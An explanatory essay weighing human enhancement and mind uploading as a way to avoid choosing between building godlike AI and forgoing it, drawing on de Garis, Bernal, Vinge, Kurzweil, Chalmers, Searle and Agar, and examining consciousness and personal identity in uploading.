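# Human enhancement and uploading as a middle path between building godlike AI and human survival

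## The choice over godlike AI and the proposal to join the machines

Human enhancement and mind uploading are two ways people might gain minds far more powerful than any human has now. Enhancement means raising the mental ability of a living or future human, through implants, genetic changes or other means, while keeping a biological brain. Uploading means moving a particular person's mind to a computer, by scanning the brain or replacing it part by part. Neither exists in a form that would let anyone keep up with a superhuman machine. Writers on artificial intelligence are still interested in them because they seem to offer a way to avoid choosing between building machines of godlike intelligence, at the risk of human extinction, and giving up building them permanently.

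Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, put that choice most starkly. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay written in 1989, he already expected brain-like computers to create the main issue of global politics in the coming century. He developed the idea in a book draft by 2001 and a conference paper in 2008. He thinks that merging with the machines would not solve the problem and would probably make things worse. Anyone who favours merging needs to answer his objection.

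### The three camps

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) expects humanity to split over whether to build artilects ("artificial intellects"), his word for artificial minds vastly more capable than any human. Cosmists want artilects to exist even at the risk of human extinction, while Terrans want nobody ever to build them because of that risk.

Terrans and Cosmists disagree about risk. De Garis argues that nobody could be sure artilects would not kill people, since a mind so far above ours might give us as little thought as we give a mosquito on the forearm. For Terrans, the only way to eliminate that risk is never to build artilects. Cosmists regard a permanent ban as a tragedy on a cosmic scale because they see artilects as the next step in evolution and worth more than humanity. De Garis admits to both feelings and is a Cosmist at heart, but he writes as a Terran to raise the alarm.

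De Garis's 2008 paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, has a section on a third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. He attributes two arguments to them. The personal one is that they could become gods themselves instead of watching other minds do so. The political one is that if every human became an artilect, there would be no Terrans left to fear artilects and no separate race of machines to fear, so the conflict would end.

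The personal argument can hold even if the political one fails. A few thousand rich people could get all the benefits described in the personal argument while everyone else faced the danger that worries the Terrans. Only the political argument offers humanity a way out. In this report, the merger position is the view based on that argument, that humans can escape the choice between Cosmist and Terran by becoming artilect-level minds.

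### How far above us?

De Garis supports his talk of godlike machines with an estimate of computing power. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to roughly 10⁴ others, which makes 10¹⁵ connections. Each connection signals at a maximum of about 10 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bit operations a second for the whole brain.

De Garis imagines a handheld artilect that stores one bit on each of its roughly 10²⁴ atoms. He supposes that each atom can switch in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ of a second, giving 10³⁹ operations a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. He also expects a style of computing that gives off no heat, so that an artilect could grow to the size of an asteroid without overheating. He estimates that this one would perform 10⁵² operations a second. The handheld artilect would be 10²⁴ times as fast as the brain, and the asteroid-sized one 10³⁶ times as fast.

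However, these are ceilings for hardware, and raw operations are not intelligence. De Garis notes that the best supercomputers of 2008 came close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but were still far from intelligent by human standards. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), names software, the finding of the right algorithms, as the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to one human insight. De Garis's dates have not held up well either. He expected handheld machines storing one bit per atom by about 2020, and none exists.

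Still, the estimate matters for merging even if it is too high by many orders of magnitude. If matter can compute at anything like these densities, a speck of it would have more computing power than a whole brain. De Garis puts the potential of a grain of sugar at trillions of times the brain's. If someone added such a grain to their head, it would do almost all of the computing there, and the person would in effect be mostly machine. This is why de Garis says that a mother who did this to her baby would in effect have killed it.

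### Implants, genes and uploading

De Garis envisions people joining the machines through implants. Such a device is called a brain-computer interface, and it reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Transferring enough information is difficult. Vinge estimated in 1993 that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. The higher rate would require a detailed map of the visual system and a very large number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the ones the brain already has would be much harder, and Vinge could suggest only that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming in the embryo.

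Genetic enhancement changes heritable genes, so it mainly affects people not yet born. The British scientist J. D. Bernal judged in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) that the method was bound to be slow and that flesh and blood would eventually limit it. Better genes could make people cleverer but could not make their neurons fire as fast as transistors switch.

Uploading abandons the biological body altogether. It depends on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The mind that then runs on the computer is called an upload. Chalmers describes several methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron, take its place, and move on to the next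 until no original neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would scan the living brain from outside in enough detail to capture individual connections, but in 2010 Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of such technology. Producing a working emulation is an engineering result, but calling it an upload adds the claim that a particular person has moved into it, which no measurement of the computer's behaviour can settle.

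### Bernal, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of merging is much older than de Garis's quarrel. In Bernal's version, people would live for 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, with time for dancing, poetry and love, and then surgeons would move the brain into a short rigid cylinder. Machinery would supply the brain with blood, and its nerves would connect to telescopes, microphones, manipulators and radio, and eventually to other brains. Later, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves, which Bernal thought would not break the continuity of consciousness. He called the details a fable, but he gave the scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of happening.

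Bernal also guessed that only perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would change, and that this might leave two human species. He saw two obstacles to such a split. Science has to recruit talent from the whole of society, and scientists feel the same loyalty to humanity as anyone else. He expected both to weaken with time. Readers of de Garis may find it odd that he thought separation would reduce hostility. His reasons were that nobody would be forcing change on the masses, and that by the time they noticed something terrible had happened, they could do nothing about it. He thought it might end with the altered beings reducing the numbers of the others until they were no longer a nuisance, or with the old humanity keeping the Earth as a "human zoo" so well run that its inhabitants do not know they are in it.

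Vinge turned the idea into a research programme. His singularity is the moment when technology produces minds greater than ours and progress escapes human control, and he would have been surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought prohibition was hopeless because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence, through networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain, is probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered kindly.

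Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer, but he admits he could not. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals creates a sinister elite. Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge concedes that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This is awkward for the merger position, which usually assumes that a mind with a human origin is safer.

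Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularize the idea, has fewer doubts. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) defines the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence, which robots the size of blood cells would bring about from inside the brain's capillaries. He starts from a figure close to de Garis's, about 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain and hence 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He expected machine capacity to pass this fixed biological total around 2030. Kurzweil keeps the same outline in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that AI will pass a demanding test of human-level conversation by 2029, that people will connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that by 2045 they will have extended their minds millions of times over. On this view AI never becomes a rival, because it becomes part of the people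 who use it. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as saying of whatever the machines then achieve that "it is we who will be doing those things".

Kurzweil now works on brain-computer interfaces as well as predicting them. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a startup whose interface would have users snort nanoparticles instead of undergoing surgery. But in a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil says that people will engineer the interfaces of about 2045 "aided by superhuman AI". If so, his proposal has a problem, because superhuman AI would exist for some years before it became part of anyone.

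### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers arrives at merging with the machines by eliminating the alternatives. If machines of greater than human intelligence exist, he sees four possibilities for us: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. He thinks many people would dislike cutting themselves off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, we share a world with the machines as their lessers. He suspects that this may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and that it would make human lives less significant even if the machines valued our happiness above everything. The remaining option is integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves.

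Chalmers's elimination of these options is less decisive than it looks. He rejects the first from a self-interested standpoint and the middle two largely because he expects people to find them unattractive. But a Terran choosing between a humble life under benevolent machines and the end of biological humanity might well take the humble life.

Chalmers writes that if we integrate with nonbiological systems, matching their speed and capacity in the long run will probably require us to dispense with our biological core entirely. By Kurzweil's figures, neurons work at several hundred cycles a second and digital circuits at several billion, a difference of about ten million to one. A mind that is part neuron and part circuit must therefore either wait for its neurons or leave them out of most of its thinking. So an implant that keeps the brain at the centre looks like a stage on the way to uploading,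 at least for anyone who means to keep up with artilects. People who wanted only to be healthier or somewhat cleverer would have no need to give up the brain.

### Would merging keep the peace?

De Garis calls the Cyborgs' hope naive, first because it works only if all of humanity changes from human to artilect at the same rate. He argues that rich countries will be able to afford the change before poor ones, and that millions of people will find it repellent and refuse. He finds it harder to judge the opposite scenario, in which becoming a cyborg proves so attractive that no Terrans remain. He grants that millions or even billions may try it once they see their friends benefit, but he expects the mixture of humans and cyborgs to frighten the remaining humans even more.

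One reply is that "the same rate" is too strict a requirement. People already live with great differences in wealth, education and military power, mostly without wars of extermination. If enhancement spread widely and in small steps, one group might never look like another species. Bernal offers some historical support, noting that classes and cultures have repeatedly seemed permanently ahead, but each time they fell or their advantages spread to everyone else.

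Unfortunately for the reply, Bernal also explains why those gaps closed. The old aristocrats differed only superficially from everybody else, and they were not improving themselves in a way that increased the distance. Neither would be true of minds that could keep upgrading. Suppose capacity doubles every year, the fast end of the range de Garis gives for computer chips, and a poor country starts ten years after a rich one. Minds in the rich country will have 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the capacity of minds in the poor one, and the ratio stays there for as long as both keep doubling. With a doubling every two years it is 2⁵, or 32. Equal rates are not even enough for equality, then; everyone would have to start together as well. Latecomers catch up only if growth hits a ceiling or the leaders share what they have. (How much a thousandfold lead in capacity would be worth in practice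 is unclear, for the reasons that apply to raw operations generally.)

Gradual adoption also needs time. De Garis calls the years between the first signs of machine intelligence and the runaway the "climbing time". If it is shorter than about five years, he thinks, the dispute will not have time to grow into a war between humans. That would also be too little time for billions of people to adopt implants gradually. If the climb is slow enough that gradual merger could work, de Garis expects the Terrans to organise and strike first, starting a war that he thinks would kill billions.

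Some critics also distrust gradual adoption because what supporters of merging see as peaceful consent may only be habit. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, warns that many people are getting used to a push to digitize everything, including humanity. This does not make war more likely, but a lack of resistance would be poor evidence that people had chosen the change.

None of this helps people who refuse to merge. For them the best proposal is a protected right to refuse, and all three of the earlier writers have some version of it. Vinge hopes they will be treated benignly, perhaps keeping the appearance of being masters. Kurzweil says that people who remain biological "really won't notice" the singularity, except that machines will seem to be their "transcendent servants", using a tiny fraction of the machines' output to meet these people's every need. Bernal leaves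 the Earth to the old humanity.

Such a right would remove one grievance, since nobody would have to change, but not the fear that makes someone a Terran. The guarantee would depend on the continuing goodwill of minds that the unmerged could neither understand nor overrule, and Terrans refuse to be in that position with artilects. De Garis finds it plausible that artilects would ignore humanity and leave, but still says that no responsible Terran leader would accept the risk. Kurzweil's assurance that the unmerged would not notice is unlikely to calm Terrans, since the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo do not notice their situation either. Supporters of merger can answer that merged people would start out with human memories and unmerged relatives, which is more than anyone can promise of a machine. This is a fair point, and it lowers the risk by an unknown amount, but not to zero, which is what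 de Garis's Terrans demand.

His second reason is that cyborgs would be hard to recognise. A few cubic millimetres of implant could leave the face and body unchanged, so a Terran would see an "artilect in human disguise", and not knowing which neighbours were human would breed paranoia. This objection is weaker than the first because it applies mainly to implants, since an upload has no human body unless someone builds it one. It also depends on Terrans still being a large group facing a hidden minority. If most people had some modest enhancement, the suspects would include one's own sister or doctor, and hatred is usually harder to sustain against people one knows. De Garis offers no evidence for the opposite view beyond his sense of how Terrans would feel.

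Governments could also require implants to be detectable, or keep a public register of cyborgs. That would let people tell from a distance who is a cyborg, but a register would also be especially useful to Terrans planning a first strike. De Garis's deeper claim is that Terrans would see advanced cyborgs as the same threat as artilects because of their power. If he is right, making cyborgs identifiable would not make Terrans any more willing to accept them.

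### What the merger position has to show

De Garis's objections show that making merging available cannot by itself settle the quarrel, though they do not prove that merging must end in war. The replies to his objections rest on assumptions that also need support. The case for merging has to establish three things.

Merger is a real alternative to building godlike AI only if it comes before superhuman AI, or develops alongside it closely enough that no independent machine gets far ahead. Chalmers allows that enhancement might be how we first reach superhuman intelligence, but also that it might come afterwards, provided by AI systems that value our improvement. Kurzweil's timetable puts it afterwards. In that case, somebody will already have built the artilects, and humanity will already have run the risk that the Terrans wanted to avoid.

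The result must also count as survival. For an individual, Chalmers divides this into whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Vinge doubts that a yes to both is enough, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing and may eventually have little fellow-feeling with the soul it began as. Similarly, for the species, if merged descendants are not humanity in any sense worth caring about, the Cyborgs' proposal would still lead to the extinction that the Terrans fear, but more slowly.

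For the proposal to work, competition must also not strip out whatever was human in the merged minds. They would share the world with each other and with synthetic AI, which engineers design or train from scratch instead of copying from a brain. Bernal described a civilised worker's limbs as parasites that demand nine-tenths of the energy in the food, and concluded that useless parts must sooner or later find new functions or disappear. An upload has no limbs, but it may have affections, a sense of humour and a need for rest. These all take up computing time that a rival without them could use for other tasks.

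## Thought experiments on whether an uploaded person survives

Merging can save people only if they survive it. Suppose engineers build a perfect emulation of a woman's brain and then destroy the original. The upload remembers her childhood, recognises her friends and says the procedure worked. Yet it may have no experiences, or it may be conscious but a different person who has her memories.

Even a proof that uploads are conscious would leave open whether anyone survives as one. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of conscious experience as Chalmers, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

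### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so that silicon organised like a brain would be conscious too. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could give rise to experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no principled reason to trust one material over the other. His main argument, which dates from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), is a story about gradual replacement. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

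In one thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals, so the rest of the brain works as usual. The surgeons repeat this until no neurons remain. At every stage, the patient behaves normally and tells anyone who asks that they are still conscious. If the final silicon brain has no experiences, the patient must have lost them along the way, either all at once or gradually.

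If experience disappeared all at once, replacing a single component took the person from full consciousness to none. Chalmers then divides that component into ten or more smaller ones and replaces them one at a time. Either experience fades over these replacements, or it disappears with one of them, and he can divide that one again. Anyone who insists on sudden disappearance must eventually say that replacing one neuron, or one piece of a neuron, ended consciousness, which Chalmers thinks is extremely unlikely.

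If experience faded, a patient halfway through might see only in black and white. This patient would still sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, praise the sunset and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. They would be conscious and able to reason well, but completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers grants that this is logically possible but finds it very hard to believe, so he concludes that experience most probably persists throughout. A companion argument, in which someone switches control back and forth between the brain and a silicon duplicate, is meant to show that the experience also stays the same in kind.

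In a simpler and much weaker version of the story, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference to experience, so replacing the next one does too, and so on to the end. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out this argument to answer it. By the same reasoning, a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. Chalmers relies on how strange a patient with half their neurons replaced would be, so he does not need to assume that small losses add up to nothing.

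### What Searle and Seth reject

John Searle, an American philosopher, did not think the halfway patient was too strange to be possible. In his best-known thought experiment, he sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following an English rule book. People outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands no Chinese. He thought computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them.

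Searle did not think that only flesh can be conscious, though he is often classed with the biological theorists. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allows that somebody might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or even vacuum tubes. But he denied that running the right program is enough, because a program leaves out what he called "the biologically specific powers of the brain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). He therefore rejects the premise that a system which keeps its organisation and behaviour must also keep its experience. If chips only run programs, Searle would expect a patient given them to go on talking normally while their experience fades.

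Other critics say that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. Anil Seth (2025) reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that the philosopher Ned Block makes this charge. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, the patient's experience would change as the chips went in, and people do not always notice when their experience changes. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) adds in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that it is unclear whom the argument should convince. Anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious will also doubt a half-silicon patient who reports that all is well. I find it hard to see how Chalmers could answer this without relying on the patient's reports.

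However, Schwitzgebel also doubts that only flesh can be conscious. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* he points out that sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, and it would be odd if ours were the only one that supports experience.

Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers this the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on the material, but thinks it can fail. If the boundary of consciousness is vague, and brain activity is conscious either as a whole or not at all, there may be a stretch of replacements during which it is indeterminate whether the patient is conscious. In that case, no single chip would switch experience off, and the patient would never have partly faded experience.

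Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to an earlier step in the thought experiment because he denies that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Neurons use nitric oxide for signalling, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism. Seth concludes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism, and that the argument therefore "fails at its first hurdle".

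But the replacement may not need to be perfect. Chalmers replied to one earlier critic that an upload only has to match the brain to within roughly its ordinary background noise, and to another that simulating a neuron's chemistry takes more detail but no new principle. Real neurons are noisy and die without anyone losing consciousness. Seth's examples do show that the replacement story assumes a great deal of engineering, which can't be taken for granted.

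The two objections have different consequences for a patient. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish biological views by whether living tissue can process information in ways that machines cannot. If it can, experiments could find out which of those abilities matter for consciousness. Finding just any difference between brains and computers would not be enough, since digital computers model the weather usefully even though the atmosphere varies continuously and they do not. If living tissue has no such abilities, a silicon brain could pass every test and still lack experience, and no experiment could support the claim that experience was missing. So if Seth is right, bad chips should change the patient's behavior and the surgeons could stop, but if Searle is right, there would be no such warning. Klatzmann and Doerig fairly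 call the untestable view scientifically inert, but they concede that it could be true, and someone about to have their brain replaced has reason to care about that.

Asking people who have already uploaded would not help either, because a faithful emulation would say the same things whether or not it was conscious. Chalmers expects that once our friends and relatives have partly silicon brains and behave normally, few of us will seriously doubt that they are conscious, and he is probably right about what people will believe. But a respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for later revival, observes that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic "by definition".

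### BioDave and DigiDave

We assume from here on that uploads are conscious. Whether they are the people they came from depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Biological theorists of identity say it is the survival of the living brain or body. Psychological theorists say it is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. Closest-continuer theorists say a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough.

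Chalmers gives one argument against survival and one for it. For the pessimistic argument, imagine that technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and start up the upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still married to Dave's wife and still owns Dave's house, and that DigiDave is a copy. The argument then runs:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
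2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Premise 2 is attractive because destroying the original seems an odd way to turn a copy into the real thing. The optimistic argument starts from a hypothetical case in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon every month for 100 months. Daveₙ is the result after *n* months, and Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation.

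1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 only restates the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Chalmers then imagines a faster replacement. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. According to the BioDave argument, Dave would not survive that, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong.

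| Theory of identity | The BioDave argument | The gradual argument | Does Dave survive destructive uploading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Accepts both premises | Denies premise 1: some replacement ends Dave | No |
| Psychological | Denies premise 1, or premise 2 if the theory forbids branching | Accepts both premises | Yes |
| Closest-continuer | Denies premise 2: with BioDave gone, DigiDave is closest | Accepts both premises | Yes |

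The view in each row has a problem. A psychological theorist who says that DigiDave is Dave must say the same of BioDave, whose memories are just as good. By the rule about *a*, *b* and *c*, BioDave and DigiDave would then be one person, though they may be in different rooms thinking different thoughts. Many such theorists therefore add that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch. But then, as with closest-continuer theories, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether someone else, BioDave, is still alive.

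Biological theorists have to say either that one of the hundred operations killed Dave or that his death had no exact moment. If the surgeons work neuron by neuron, the first answer seems to imply that losing a single neuron can be fatal, yet we lose neurons all the time. The second answer fits ordinary death, which also happens cell by cell, and no doctor can name the cell whose loss ends a life. Chalmers mentions a reply of this kind, on which survival comes in degrees, but finds no good reason to think that Dave is slowly dying rather than surviving.

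Chalmers is unsure but leans towards optimism. He would hesitate before destructive uploading, but would happily choose gradual uploading if the alternative were to live on in an ever slower biological body. His confidence in gradual uploading rests on continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout and no replacement interrupts his experience, he has a single stream of consciousness from the first operation to the last, which Chalmers considers extremely strong evidence that Dave remains the same person.

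### Schneider's objection, and whether slower is safer

The philosopher Susan Schneider has long warned that merging with AI could end the person who merges. She and Joseph Corabi argue that an uploaded person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, and that objects don't move that way. Chalmers replies that some do, since a university can move between towns by decree and a database can move between computers. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because whether it is still the same university is partly up to its trustees, and few people think their own survival depends on that kind of decision.

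Corabi and Schneider also apply the objection to gradual uploading. They suppose that technicians could gradually upload one person to two places at once. If consciousness continued in both, continuity could not be what makes someone the same person, because one person cannot become two. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the procedure. Technicians wire the new parts into the working brain from the start, so no finished copy ever wakes up elsewhere. A spare set of parts could continue someone's consciousness only if it played a role in the brain, and then it would belong to the same single system. If that system later split in two, the puzzle would come from the splitting, and it would also arise if surgeons divided a living brain.

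Many people share Chalmers's preference for the gradual method. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is a mistake to think gradual replacement preserves the person while scan-and-copy only makes a copy. They assume that both methods produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom, and connect the two methods through an imagined procedure in which tiny devices replace every neuron at the same instant.

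Scan-and-copy differs from this instant replacement mainly in distance, since the new brain may be across the room. But even a device right beside a neuron takes over its work from some 10 to 100 microns away. Wiley and Koene calculate that these small jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over the whole brain. If they do no harm, it is hard to see why a move of a few metres would. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be fast. Finishing in 100 days would require replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in a day would require a million. Wiley and Koene see no rate at which survival could plausibly turn into death, and they think a mixture of the two makes no sense. They conclude that either scan-and-copy and gradual replacement both preserve the person or neither does, and they favour the view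 that both do.

Wiley and Koene make a good case that distance is irrelevant, but their case against speed is weaker. Much of it relies on the finished brains being identical, and Chalmers's twin shows that two identical brains can belong to two different people. A brain's history may therefore matter as well as its structure. It does in the philosopher Barry Dainton's theory, which holds that a person lasts as long as their stream of consciousness, or the capacity for one, continues. Gradual replacement preserves that capacity, while freezing and slicing a brain destroys it. Wiley and Koene would reply that nothing could detect such a difference, so we should prefer the simpler theory, but nothing could detect that a person had survived scan-and-copy either.

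Gradual replacement also has a practical advantage, which Wiley and Koene set aside. The patient can stop partway if their memory or speech begins to fail. This protects them against bad engineering, but not against the loss of experience Searle had in mind, which would have no outward sign.

### If identity is not what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons who put the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, where each half wakes up with his memories and character. The man cannot be identical to both survivors, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one of them. Yet it would be absurd to say that he has died when both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which one person can have with two successors, rather than identity.

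Parfit's position makes the BioDave argument much less troubling. Dave can accept that DigiDave is not strictly him and still have, in DigiDave, nearly everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) summarises Parfit's position and includes the suggestion that fear of death might lessen.

Parfit's view would not answer the doubt about consciousness, because an upload without experiences has no memories or hopes in the sense he cared about. Psychological connection also comes in degrees, so a person who uploads and stays much the same keeps most of what matters, while one who becomes a million times more intelligent over a weekend may keep very little, whichever body they started in.

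Chalmers also suspects that Parfit's position is unstable. We care about our memories and character continuing because we take them as signs that we ourselves will be there. If there is no deep fact about whether we will be, it is unclear why we should still care specially about those connections. He is tempted by the extreme view that nobody has any special reason to care about their own future, though he cannot stop caring about his. In that respect, uploading would be the same as waking up tomorrow. The extreme view would also weaken the personal case for merging, because people would have little reason to want to become gods themselves rather than have some other god exist.

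It may be too early to say that there are no deeper facts about whether an uploaded person survives. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) compares the question with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a thoughtful person might have said that when a woman had several partners, being the father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Then biologists discovered DNA, and many people came to regard it as relevant. A future science of consciousness might similarly uncover facts that people regard as relevant to personal identity, and it might show that an emulation on an ordinary computer is somebody else.

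### Agar's wager

People may have to decide about uploading before philosophers agree. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that they should refuse even if they think it would probably work. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will offer very long and healthy lives to people who keep their brains. Uploading would then risk such a life for a gain they may not need.

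Agar uses an 80% chance that an upload would be conscious as an example. He does not put numbers on the outcomes, but suppose a long biological life with modest enhancements is worth 100, death is worth 0, and a successful uploaded life is worth *U*.

| Choice | Upload is conscious and is you (80%) | Upload is not conscious (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your brain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
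| Upload and destroy your brain | *U* | 0 | 0.8 × *U* |

Uploading is the better bet only if *U* is more than 125. This threshold falls to about 105 if the chance of failure is 5%, and rises to 200 if it is 50%. The first column also combines two conditions, that the upload is conscious and that it is the same person. If there is an 80% chance that it is conscious and, given that, a 70% chance that it is the same person, the chance of success is only 56% and *U* has to exceed about 179.

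Agar argues that value does not grow in step with power, so even if Kurzweil is right about minds millions of times more powerful, such a life need not be worth more than 179. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Modest enhancement would likewise satisfy most of the desires people have. Agar also suspects that radical enhancement might be worse by our present standards, since a vastly more powerful mind might stop caring about its children. If *U* is therefore below 100, uploading is a bad bet even if it is certain to work.

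Neil Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, takes Agar's principle to be that any chance of death makes uploading irrational. He objects that almost everything we do carries some risk of death, so the principle would forbid nearly everything. John Danaher (2014), in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*, explains that Agar concedes that the size of the risk matters and falls back on modesty, arguing that when informed and honest people disagree with you, you should take seriously the chance that they are right. Agar says that he is fairly sure of his own philosophical views but would not bet his life on them for a small reward. Danaher points out that this only restates the wager. Levy disputes whether the reward is small, because people who have already enhanced themselves may want things that we do not.

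The wager also depends on the alternative to uploading. For someone dying of cancer, keeping their brain may be worth only 5, and at Agar's odds any uploaded life worth more than 6.25 is a better bet. Agar accepts this but expects life extension to arrive before uploading, leaving few candidates in that position. Danaher replies that this forecast doesn't help someone who must choose without life extension.

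A more serious difficulty for Agar comes from his own paper, where he doubts that biological humans could keep a stable peace with uploaded minds whose powers grow exponentially. If enough other people upload anyway, or if synthetic AI creates the same danger, keeping your brain is no longer the safe option in the table. Suppose it gives you only an even chance of the long life worth 100. Its expected value is then 50, and at Agar's odds uploading has a higher expected value once *U* passes 62.5, provided that uploads would be safer. So the wager, though good advice in a calm world, is much weaker advice in a race, which is the situation that leads people to propose merging.

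### How far an implant can go

Agar would let surgeons replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process visual information, but not the parts that we consider essential to conscious thought. The line between them is hard to locate. He imagines an implant that takes over mental arithmetic. When you multiply five by five, the answer comes to you and you say "25". It would be hard to tell whether the implant had thought about the calculation or had only delivered the result to the part of you that still thinks. If Searle is right, a long series of such implants could shrink your mind as dementia does, but you would not make the mistakes that let a dementia patient notice that something is wrong.

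Even the periphery is open to doubt. Researchers have implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who reported simple visual experiences. Klatzmann and Doerig observe that anyone who thinks biology matters regardless of what it does must wonder whether the patient saw anything. Hardly anyone does, which may count against the view. But the electrodes stimulate living cortex, which can still produce the experience, so the case is little evidence that a chip replacing the cortex would do the same.

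Adding parts is safer than replacing them, at least to begin with. A person who keeps a whole living brain has lost nothing that a biological theorist cares about, however much hardware they attach to it. But Agar says uploading happens when electronics becomes the main vehicle of someone's psychology, and addition alone could get them there. If an implant does 99 times as much of a person's thinking as their neurons do, then 99% of that thinking is electronic, even if no neurons have been removed. When the brain dies, the question of whether the person has died with it will be the same one that Dave faced after 99 months.

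Psychological theorists would set a different limit. They could allow surgeons to replace every neuron if memory and character continued, but they have reason to worry about an implant that removes nothing yet transforms the person overnight. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at each stage. Someone hurrying to keep pace with synthetic AI may not have time for that. Agar's stopping point requires no such hurry, but people who stopped there would still depend on slow neurons, and Chalmers expected that this limit on speed would eventually force people to give up their biological core.

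## Arguments on whether merged descendants would be humanity surviving

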